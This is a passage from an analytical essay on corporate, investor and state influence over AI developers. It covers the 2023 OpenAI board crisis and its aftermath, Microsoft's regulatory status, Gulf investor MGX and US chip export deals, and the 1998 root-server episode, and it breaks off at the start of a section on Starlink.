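On Monday, staff published an open letter to the board calling for the directors to resign and Altman to return. They wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that they themselves might leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press saw a copy with signatures from a majority of the staff but could not confirm that every name belonged to an employee, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Sutskever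 had changed sides by then, which left three directors holding out.

The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

On Tuesday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said publicly that the company would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to join. Altman and the remaining directors kept negotiating, and at about ten that night OpenAI announced his return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier. Altman did not get everything he might have wanted. He and Brockman stayed off the board, and an outside law firm was to investigate what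 had happened. The following week, Altman and Taylor told the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

### Why the directors acted

The directors said little in public at the time. Much of what they have said since comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

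Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it only to the independent directors, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported that he accused Altman in the memo of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Toner testified that an approach from Sutskever was one starting point for the decision, according to Global News. McCauley said the board was hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the company when the risks from AI were about to rise.

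The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows what worried them. Toner and McCauley first learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", and Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

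Altman blamed "misunderstandings" for the breakdown and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, Altman said he believed he was honest, DW reported.

The law firm WilmerHale had already investigated, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, chose the firm and oversaw its work. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to that summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their "broad discretion", but had rushed, made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This does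 not clear him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing obliges it to.

WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. This finding and Sutskever's memo can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. The directors do not appear to have thought any particular product was dangerous, but if Altman did not keep them informed, they could not count on hearing about one that was.

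No court has decided whose account is correct. On 18 May 2026 the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The case put the main participants under oath and made hundreds of internal documents public, although Musk's lawyers had picked many of them as exhibits to support his claims.

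### What made the board give way

The best direct evidence comes from Sutskever, because he voted both to dismiss Altman and to bring him back. He testified that he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". This suggests that pressure from the staff led to the reversal. If nearly all of them had left, the board would have kept legal control of the company and its models, but would have had hardly anyone to run or improve them.

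A threat to resign is usually hard to carry out, since people who leave lose their salaries and often some of their shares. Suppose, using invented figures, that an OpenAI engineer's shares were worth $5 million if Altman came back and the share sale went ahead, but only $1 million if he stayed away. If she left with no other offer, she would lose even the $1 million. If Microsoft matched the $5 million, she would have that amount whether Altman returned or she followed him out. Signing the letter would then cost her nothing, while staying under the old board would cost her $4 million. Many employees were no doubt loyal to Altman or angry with the directors, and Microsoft's offer let them act on those feelings without a financial sacrifice.

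Microsoft's offer also made closing OpenAI a poor last resort for the directors. According to the staff letter, they had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, and a nonprofit that puts humanity's interests above profit might prefer no company to a dangerous one. Microsoft, however, had a licence to OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, and was about to get most of its researchers. Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue. Closing OpenAI would therefore have moved the work to a company with no nonprofit board above it. A director worried about safety could reasonably have thought that worse than taking Altman back.

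Microsoft could also have used OpenAI's need for computing power as leverage. It was OpenAI's only supplier in 2023, so it could in principle have slowed the company's research or products, but there is no public evidence that it threatened to do so that week. The Competition and Markets Authority, which read both companies' internal documents, found that Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the directors and dealt mostly with Altman and other executives. The directors knew without being warned how much they depended on Microsoft, but they had also known this on Friday, when they dismissed Altman without consulting it.

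The investors behind the share sale could walk away or offer less, which gave employees a reason to want the crisis over quickly. But there is little evidence that this changed the outcome, partly because Microsoft was prepared to compensate employees for what they would lose. When the Competition and Markets Authority listed who had helped bring Altman back, it named Microsoft, Altman himself, OpenAI's executives and the staff, but no other investor.

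The staff's threat to leave was probably decisive, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made it effective within days. If the staff had not threatened to leave, Microsoft would have hired two executives and a handful of researchers, and the board might have survived. The staff could have gone elsewhere without Microsoft's offer. Nadella testified that he was trying to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But few employers could have offered to take on 770 people over a weekend, and a slower revolt would have given the directors time to explain themselves. The British regulator similarly called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events, and thought that Altman might not have returned without the company's support.

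Executives helped to organise the revolt. The petition came from both staff and executives, and the letter cited advice from OpenAI's leadership team that the board should resign. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". This evidence is second-hand, and the two men would have had good reason to call their colleagues anyway.

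### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday, while he held no office at OpenAI, Altman texted with three Microsoft executives about who should sit on the board that would oversee him. When he asked about Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, Nadella said no and Scott added a "strong strong no". Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he opposed both because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*.

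GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". Microsoft did not get its way on every candidate. Its president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman defended the choice, asking "can you guys live with it?", and Summers got the seat. Nadella pointed out in court that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The regulator likewise concluded that Microsoft's part in choosing directors was not decisive. But Microsoft was holding a job open for Altman and his staff while he negotiated, so its opinion was hard to disregard. One of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, joined the board in March 2024.

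Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". This was a sensible priority for an investor with $13 billion at risk, but it was narrower than the nonprofit's mission, under which the directors were supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of any investor's.

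### How regulators classified Microsoft's influence

The Competition and Markets Authority began its investigation in December 2023 because Microsoft might have gained more control over OpenAI during the crisis. British merger law recognises three levels of control.

| Level | What the holder can do |
| --- | --- |
| Material influence | Affect the other company's policy in ways that matter |
| De facto control | Decide the other company's policy in practice, without majority ownership |
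| Controlling interest | Decide the other company's policy by outvoting everyone else |

Moving up a level can count as a merger, which the authority may review and, if necessary, block. "Policy" here means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. Under this law, influence depends on how a relationship works in practice, so a supplier or lender can have it without owning shares. This is one of the few areas of law that deal directly with real rather than formal authority.

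The authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft admitted during the investigation that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, but in September 2024 it told the authority about Microsoft's levers over five critical inputs. The inputs are redacted in the published decision, as are most of the examples of how Microsoft used its position.

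Court documents give two examples of how Microsoft could influence OpenAI without a vote. In 2022 OpenAI's staff were working towards $100 million in revenue, and Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach that target to keep receiving Microsoft's investment. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella whether he had a preference about when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. Musk's donations gave him little influence over OpenAI after he left because he had already handed over the money, whereas Microsoft paid in stages, and partly in computing power that it had yet to deliver.

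But OpenAI also found new investors, looked for computing power elsewhere and worked with other companies, none of which suited Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply computing power, and the authority said this change had weighed heavily in its conclusion. The decision therefore concerns the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and does not settle how much control Microsoft had in November 2023.

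Because Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, the authority had no power to review the partnership. The deadline for reviewing the material influence Microsoft first gained in 2019 had also passed. The authority stressed that its decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless to competition. Under merger law, it would in any case have assessed whether weaker competition would hurt customers, not whether a nonprofit could still enforce its mission.

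In January 2025, FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in profits or revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to influence decisions and to get exclusive or preferential treatment. At least one cloud company got advance notice of important decisions, and at least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. One partnership effectively barred the AI developer from releasing a new model on its own before offering it through its partner's cloud.

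The developers had also agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner could not pay. The arrangement therefore limited the investor's risk while making it harder for the developer to change suppliers. The FTC staff did not say whether any of this was illegal, and they anonymised many details in their report, so readers often cannot tell which company had which right.

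The staff also drew attention to an older connection to Microsoft through Reid Hoffman, an investor who sat on both companies' boards for more than three years before leaving OpenAI's in March 2023. If he had stayed until November, the four directors would have had a colleague with duties to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. This would make it easier to raise money on normal terms. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent because, as a Microsoft executive testified, Microsoft's approval rights covered changes to OpenAI's structure. Those rights were designed to protect Microsoft's investment, but they also gave it bargaining power over the restructuring.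 OpenAI had already told the British regulator that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence.

The companies completed the change in October 2025.

| | November 2023 | After October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's role | Controlled the company and received profits above the caps | Controls the company, as the OpenAI Foundation, and owns a minority of its shares |
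| Microsoft's returns | Capped | Uncapped, from a stake of about 27 per cent |
| Microsoft's rights after AGI | None | Included in its licence |
| Computing power | Microsoft supplied all of it | OpenAI uses other suppliers too, but promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft |

Nadella acknowledged in court that Microsoft now owns more of the company than the foundation does, and said this was because Microsoft had taken the risk. The foundation still chooses the company's directors, so its power does not depend on the size of its stake.

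The company's board can dismiss Altman today, and if it refused, the foundation could replace the board's members. In practice, the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. In May 2026 the foundation had eight: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If that board decides by simple majority, four of its seven members could dismiss Altman, the same number that dismissed him in 2023. They would not need permission from Microsoft or any other shareholder.

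The new board would start from a stronger position than the old one. Its members have more experience running large organisations, it has set up a whistleblower hotline, and it knows it must explain itself to staff. It also depends less on Microsoft. But it has more investors to worry about. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Amazon put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank put in $30 billion each. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares. Dismissing a chief executive without warning could now cost shareholders far more than it could have in 2023. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power and chips that AI companies need.

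It is less clear who oversees the foundation. Its directors still choose their successors, as the old board did. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, were involved in the restructuring and could take the foundation to court if its directors neglected its mission. They come closest to being an outside authority over it, but they also have many other charities to supervise.

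### Were the staff holding the board to account?

The staff revolt arguably gave the directors some of the accountability they had lacked. Nobody outside the board could remove the four directors, who had made a drastic decision and barely explained it. According to WilmerHale, they had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Almost all the staff, the people who knew the company best, then signed a letter under their own names demanding that the directors reverse the decision or resign.

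This is a strong argument against the old board, which had designed no check on itself, but a weaker defence of the outcome. The staff had not seen Sutskever's memo, so they judged the dismissal without the evidence behind it. That was largely the directors' own fault, since they could have told employees more, but it means that the 747 signatures show how much the staff wanted Altman back and are little evidence of whether he had misled the board.

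The board was supposed to act for humanity in general, but the employees also had a personal stake in the outcome through their OpenAI shares and the jobs waiting for them at Microsoft. Even those who sincerely believed in Altman stood to gain financially from his return, and nobody can tell from a signature which reason mattered more. People outside the company, who would bear much of the risk from a badly governed AI developer, had no part in the decision.

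The revolt mainly made the directors more accountable to the staff and the chief executive less accountable to the board. It showed that staff could remove directors, and that a chief executive with loyal staff and a rich partner can survive dismissal by a board that has every right to dismiss him. Employees could use the same power to protect the public from a chief executive who was doing something dangerous. But they would need another employer willing to take them in, and a large investor might be less willing to pay $25 billion to help people who wanted to slow down the company it had invested in.

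Employees can have a say in who runs a company without threatening to resign en masse. German law gives them up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, where their representatives see the evidence before they vote and have the same legal duties as the other members. OpenAI's staff had no vote on Friday, but by Tuesday their threat to resign had given them something close to a veto, and they had no duty to anyone in how they used it.

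## Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed: a national security adviser who funds AI companies

Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI by supplying most of its money and computing power. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs MGX, an investment firm that has put money into OpenAI and two of its competitors, Anthropic and xAI, but he has no post at any of the three. He is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven Gulf monarchies, and the American press sometimes calls him the "spy sheikh".

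### His offices and who could remove him

Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed, who also rules Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates. An earlier president made Tahnoon national security adviser in 2016, and he became deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in March 2023, according to The National's *Profile* (2023). That month he also took over the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest state fund, after a government council restructured it, as Al Amir reported in *Sheikh Tahnoun*.

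He also chairs G42, an AI and cloud-computing company that founded MGX with the state investor Mubadala. According to Gulf Business' 2025 profile, *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan*, he also chairs another state fund, the country's largest bank and two conglomerates, and controls more than $1.4 trillion in assets. Few other people have both access to a country's intelligence reports and control over that much of its money.

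Tahnoon's state posts are formal and public, but he answers for them only to his brother Mohamed, the president. As security adviser, he reports to Mohamed as chairman of the country's security council. Mohamed could probably end all of Tahnoon's state appointments by decree, although Tahnoon would keep his private wealth. No one else could do so, because the UAE has no political parties and its federal assembly only advises the government.

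### What MGX owns

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX first invested in OpenAI in 2024. It made its larger deals in 2026, when it also closed a $49 billion fund for AI investments. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), a CNBC report, lists four funding rounds that MGX joined in the first half of that year.

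| Company | Date in 2026 | MGX's part | Size of the whole round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | January | Investor | $20 billion |
| Anthropic | February | Co-leader | $30 billion |
| OpenAI | March | Co-leader | $122 billion |
| Anthropic | May | Investor | $65 billion |

MGX supplied only part of each of these sums, and few public figures show how much. It bought more Anthropic shares when the company went public in November. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* cites an MGX spokesperson who put the firm's paper profit on Anthropic at about $20 billion. That is roughly 2 per cent of investors' valuation of the company in May, so MGX's holding is probably no more than a few per cent. The only figure for OpenAI comes from an anonymous, unverified web page, *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), which gives MGX 0.69 per cent.

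A stake that size can be passive, giving its owner only a financial interest in the company, or it can come with votes, a board seat or access to information that others don't get. Since 2018, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks has been able to examine even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a part in decisions about the technology.

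Reports of MGX's deals mention no board seat at any of the three companies, and its votes would have little effect. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so the founders would win even if every other shareholder sided with MGX. Ordinary Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, carry one vote each. A separate trust elects most of the directors. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, Musk can outvote all other shareholders combined, and at OpenAI the foundation chooses the directors.

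### How the companies justified taking the money

Amodei explained his reasons in a message to Anthropic's staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025. He wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his view that a company can hardly operate on the principle that "no bad person" may ever gain from its success. He called this a real downside and said he was not thrilled about it. The article compares the message with his earlier argument that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

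According to WIRED, Amodei thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He thought building large data centres in the region would give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain, but that a purely financial stake need not. He also saw that investors who might join the next round would have some soft power over the company. He proposed taking what money he could get without conditions and refusing any that came with them.

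The case for Anthropic accepting Gulf investment depends on what would have happened if it had refused. If the Gulf funds had put the same money into OpenAI and xAI, the rulers would have become just as rich and Anthropic would have fallen behind. Amodei made roughly this argument, and regretted that the companies had not held back together. But every company can say the same about its rivals, so the argument would justify taking money from almost any investor. It is also hard to check, because nobody knows how much Anthropic could have raised elsewhere in 2025.

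OpenAI made a more political case, presenting its planned data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a programme to help other countries build on AI from democracies so that they would not turn to China. That is a reasonable aim for American policy, but it doesn't explain why hosting American computers would make a monarchy more democratic or easier to restrain.

MGX says it is supporting Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (The National, 2026). Interpretability research is the study of how models produce their answers. An investor can sincerely want such research without having any say in whether it happens.

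### What an investor like this could compel, block or learn

MGX could not use its votes to compel any of the three companies to act. It may have been able to block a few decisions while the companies were private, if it had protective vetoes like Microsoft's at OpenAI. Such vetoes usually lapse when a company goes public, and they would not let MGX stop the release of a model.

MGX could also refuse to invest again, which is what Amodei was worried about. Suppose a company is raising $30 billion, and a fund offers $5 billion of it on a condition the company dislikes. Refusing costs the company $1 billion in funding if other investors would fill $4 billion of the gap, but $4 billion if they would fill only $1 billion. The condition looks more acceptable in the second case.

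By late 2026 Anthropic could easily turn down or replace a single investor such as MGX. In November, investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it was selling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But its position could worsen, because it has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. If investors lose their enthusiasm for AI, the few funds that can still make very large investments will matter much more. Abu Dhabi would not be the only source of such money, since Qatar's state fund also invested again in May.

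Google has a stronger position than MGX. Anthropic's prospectus projected that Google would own 13.7 per cent of the company and Amazon 14.7 per cent, in shares that generally have no votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). But Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to contracts attached to the prospectus (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026), so Anthropic has to keep growing to be sure of that money. No comparable term for MGX is known.

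It is harder to say what MGX can learn. Varghese reports that its directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI in October, before either company had listed. A board chaired by a security official was therefore comparing the finances of two competitors. Financial results are much less sensitive than technology, though, and nothing published suggests that MGX has seen model weights or unreleased models. A national security adviser would want to know early if an AI company had found weaknesses in encryption, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, but owning shares gives him no right to be told.

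MGX has more direct influence through the data centres it owns. It and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. The owner of a building full of AI chips can become a technical gatekeeper, as Musk did with Colossus. However, MGX shares ownership of Aligned with large American investors, and the buildings are subject to American courts. Data centres in Abu Dhabi would give Tahnoon much more control.

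### The chip agreement and the dependence on Washington

*Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington* (Soliman, 2025) describes a March 2025 visit during which Tahnoon met Trump and senior officials to discuss technology. On 15 May, when Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a campus of AI data centres there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than sixteen times that of Colossus 1. G42 is building the campus, and OpenAI and the software company Oracle are to run its first large part, called Stargate UAE.

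The campus needs American chips. The agreement would reportedly let the UAE buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies working there. The governments described the conditions only in outline. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to stop chips from reaching third countries, chiefly China. American companies would operate the data centres, and the UAE would pay for facilities in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

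Chip exports still needed licences after the agreement. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That was a small part of what was reported in May. The department approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company.

Washington had already used this dependence to change how G42 behaved. American officials worried about the company's links with China, and by early 2024 G42 had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Chinese equipment from its systems. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. MGX, by contrast, is not known to have a board seat at any American AI company.

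Tahnoon appears to depend on the United States far more than the AI companies depend on him. Anthropic would look for another investor if he withdrew his money, but G42 could not find equally good chips in the same quantity if the United States stopped supplying them. Although G42 would keep the chips it already had, they age quickly, and a 5-gigawatt campus needs new ones every year.

The American government gave up some of this advantage in July 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, Reuters, 2026) reports that under a new rule, G42 and its cloud business, Core42, no longer need licences for AI chips. Officials could previously stop a shipment by not approving it, but now they have to rewrite a published rule, which takes effort and will offend an ally. In the same rule, the government promised to "favorably review" applications involving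 MGX.

The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it was unclear what the United States had got in return. The two views are compatible, since a government can reward an ally for past help without getting a new promise.

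Stargate UAE complicates the comparison for OpenAI, because a host government can cut off electricity, delay permits or send police into a building, whatever the lease says. If OpenAI stores model weights there, it has to trust its encryption and its American operators to keep the weights from a state whose security adviser chairs the company that leases out the site. The United States could retaliate by stopping further chip shipments, but it could not get back copied weights. The protection therefore depends on how willing Washington is to act against Tahnoon, and the president's family has been in business with him since January 2025.

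### World Liberty Financial

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company whose co-founders include Donald Trump's three sons. *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (Bloomberg News, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on company documents and unnamed sources, that Tahnoon's representatives signed a contract with Eric Trump four days before his father's inauguration to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million. Of the first payment of $250 million, $187 million went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

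The deal stayed secret for a year. After the *Journal* reported it, a World Liberty spokesman confirmed it to the *New York Times*, according to EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture*. The buyer, Aryam Investment 1, was to get two board seats, and G42 executives took them, according to Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm*. Tahnoon's side therefore got more formal rights in the president's family business than MGX is known to have in any frontier AI company.

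The two sides have done more business since. According to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth exactly one dollar. The issuer holds the buyer's dollars and can earn interest on them. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use. In August 2026 the *Journal* reported that Tahnoon and other investors also held 49 per cent of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). A federal regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

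World Liberty denied that the sale had anything to do with chips. Trump told reporters that he had not known about it and that his sons handled the business. He has repeatedly said that his cryptocurrency companies create no conflict of interest, as Weiss (2026) noted in Fortune.

World Liberty has confirmed the sale, but the account of how the money was divided relies on the *Journal*'s documents and sources. Nobody has shown that Trump or any other official approved chips for the UAE in exchange for the investment, that Trump knew of it when he announced the campus, or that he would have decided differently without it. The order of events proves little, because there were other reasons for the agreement. Sacks and other officials wanted the Gulf to buy American chips rather than Chinese ones, and Nvidia wanted the sales. Humain, which had no known stake in World Liberty, got the same licence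 as G42.

Trump's statement that there is no conflict of interest is much harder to accept. A conflict exists when someone's private interests could affect a public decision, whether or not they do. Trump's family received money from the chairman of a company that needed his government's permission to buy chips, and the family could lose future business if he refused. The criminal law that required Sacks to get a waiver for his investments does not apply to presidents, so nobody had to examine or approve the arrangement. Members of Congress who debated the chip agreement in 2025 did not know about the sale. When the July 2026 rule came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks. Congress can question Lutnick but cannot make Tahnoon appear.

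## One person at the switch: the internet's root in 1998, Starlink in 2022 and Grok in 2025

Unlike Tahnoon, whose firm invests in AI companies, a technical gatekeeper can change a system directly. The gatekeeper may be a trusted administrator, the system's owner, or an employee with the right permissions. In 1998 Jon Postel, an administrator, redirected part of the internet's address system with an email. In 2022, according to Reuters, Elon Musk had SpaceX cut off satellite coverage over a battlefield. In 2025 xAI, then a separate Musk company, blamed unauthorised changes for some of the strange behaviour of its chatbot, Grok.

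### Postel and the root servers

Computers find each other on the internet by number, but people use names such as example.com. A chain of directories turns the names into numbers. At the top of the chain, thirteen root servers direct computers to the directory for each ending, such as .com or .uk. An ending works for ordinary users only if it is on the root servers' list, so whoever edits the list decides which endings exist.

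In 1998 the company Network Solutions ran the main root server, known as A, under a US government contract. The operators of the other twelve root servers copied the list from A. Postel, a researcher at the University of Southern California, ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which set policy for the list. The Defense Department paid for his work, but his influence came mostly from the trust of engineers who had built the network with him over three decades.

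Nobody was sure what formal authority he had. Froomkin (2000) describes a dispute in 1997, when a firm asked Network Solutions to add about 530 new endings to the list. Network Solutions replied that it could change the list only if IANA told it to. IANA denied having any authority over Network Solutions and said it could not create new endings without a consensus among internet users. The National Science Foundation, which had hired Network Solutions, then told the company to add nothing. The agency that held the contract therefore had more control over the list than the man engineers regarded as in charge of it.

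On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed some of the operators and asked them to copy the list from IANA's machine instead of from the A server. The email, reproduced in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* (Simon, 2002), called the request "a small step" towards a time when IANA would edit and publish the list itself. Postel's copy was identical to the official one, so users noticed nothing. But Froomkin points out that Postel could later have changed his copy and created new endings on his own. If Network Solutions had kept the old list, a name might then have worked or failed depending on which root server a computer used.

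Sources disagree about how many operators complied. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five of the twelve had switched. The Dutch trade paper Computable (1998) wrote that Postel had emailed six and that they did exactly what he asked, while Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) gives the number as eight. Simon wrote, in a message that Touch (2002) forwarded to the same mailing list, that the operators went along because they trusted Postel's judgment, even if some had doubts.

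*Jon Postel's papers* (Carpenter, 2025) quotes a message in which John Gilmore, an internet activist, recalled how the government found out. Gilmore thought that one operator, probably the army's, had told Network Solutions, which alerted Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's senior adviser on the internet. Gilmore was not a neutral witness, because he belonged to a group that wanted to sell names under seven new endings and he feared that Network Solutions would block them.

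Magaziner phoned Postel and told him to undo the change. Accounts differ on how hard he pushed. CircleID (2016) says someone threatened to bring in the FBI, and Magaziner reportedly said he had warned Postel of criminal charges, although Froomkin could not tell which law would have applied. Magaziner was gentler in public. He told reporters that Postel was within his rights and that he trusted Postel, but admitted the timing was "a bit dicey", according to Tech Monitor. Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, said the government was "very concerned" that nobody had consulted it, according to a press report quoted in NANOG's *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (2003). On 3 February Postel told the operators that the "test" was complete and asked them to go back to copying from A.

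Accounts differ on whether this was a test. Dave Crocker, an engineer who took part in the mailing-list discussion, said that Postel wanted to be sure the operators could bypass Network Solutions if it stopped following the rules. Simon disagreed because the original email did not mention a test, and the operators he had interviewed had not heard the word at the time. Magaziner had told him in a taped interview that Postel suggested calling it a test to save face. The email fits Simon's reading better, since it announced a lasting change in who managed the list. But that does not make it a hijacking, since in Simon's view Postel was trying to put control of the list where he sincerely believed it belonged.

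Magaziner's authority was also informal. Gilmore wrote that Magaziner "had no actual authority" over the internet but had the president's ear, so many people deferred to him. Postel could redirect the servers, but his work depended on government money, and a presidential adviser could make him back down with a phone call.

The government was already planning to reorganise the system. Two days after Postel's email, it published a proposal known as the Green Paper, but abandoned it because of strong opposition. In June 1998 it issued a non-binding White Paper instead. This called for a private non-profit organisation, with an international board and open decision-making, to take over IANA's staff and decide when to add new endings.

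Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, set up the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) to do this. They wrote its bylaws and recruited its board in private, and Postel's reputation helped ICANN win acceptance. He was due to become its chief technical officer, but died in October 1998, while the organization was still being formed.

ICANN's power came from contracts with the Commerce Department, which could have ended them and chosen another body. The contracts gave a written basis to work that had depended on trust in one man. It was less clear that ICANN would answer to internet users. Froomkin argues that its early structure favoured companies and gave individual holders of internet names no representation. The Commerce Department gave up its oversight in October 2016, and ICANN then answered mainly to the companies, governments and technical groups that take part in it.

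### Starlink over Kherson

Starlink provides internet access through satellites and portable terminals. SpaceX can turn off coverage in particular areas. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink to fly drones and aim artillery.

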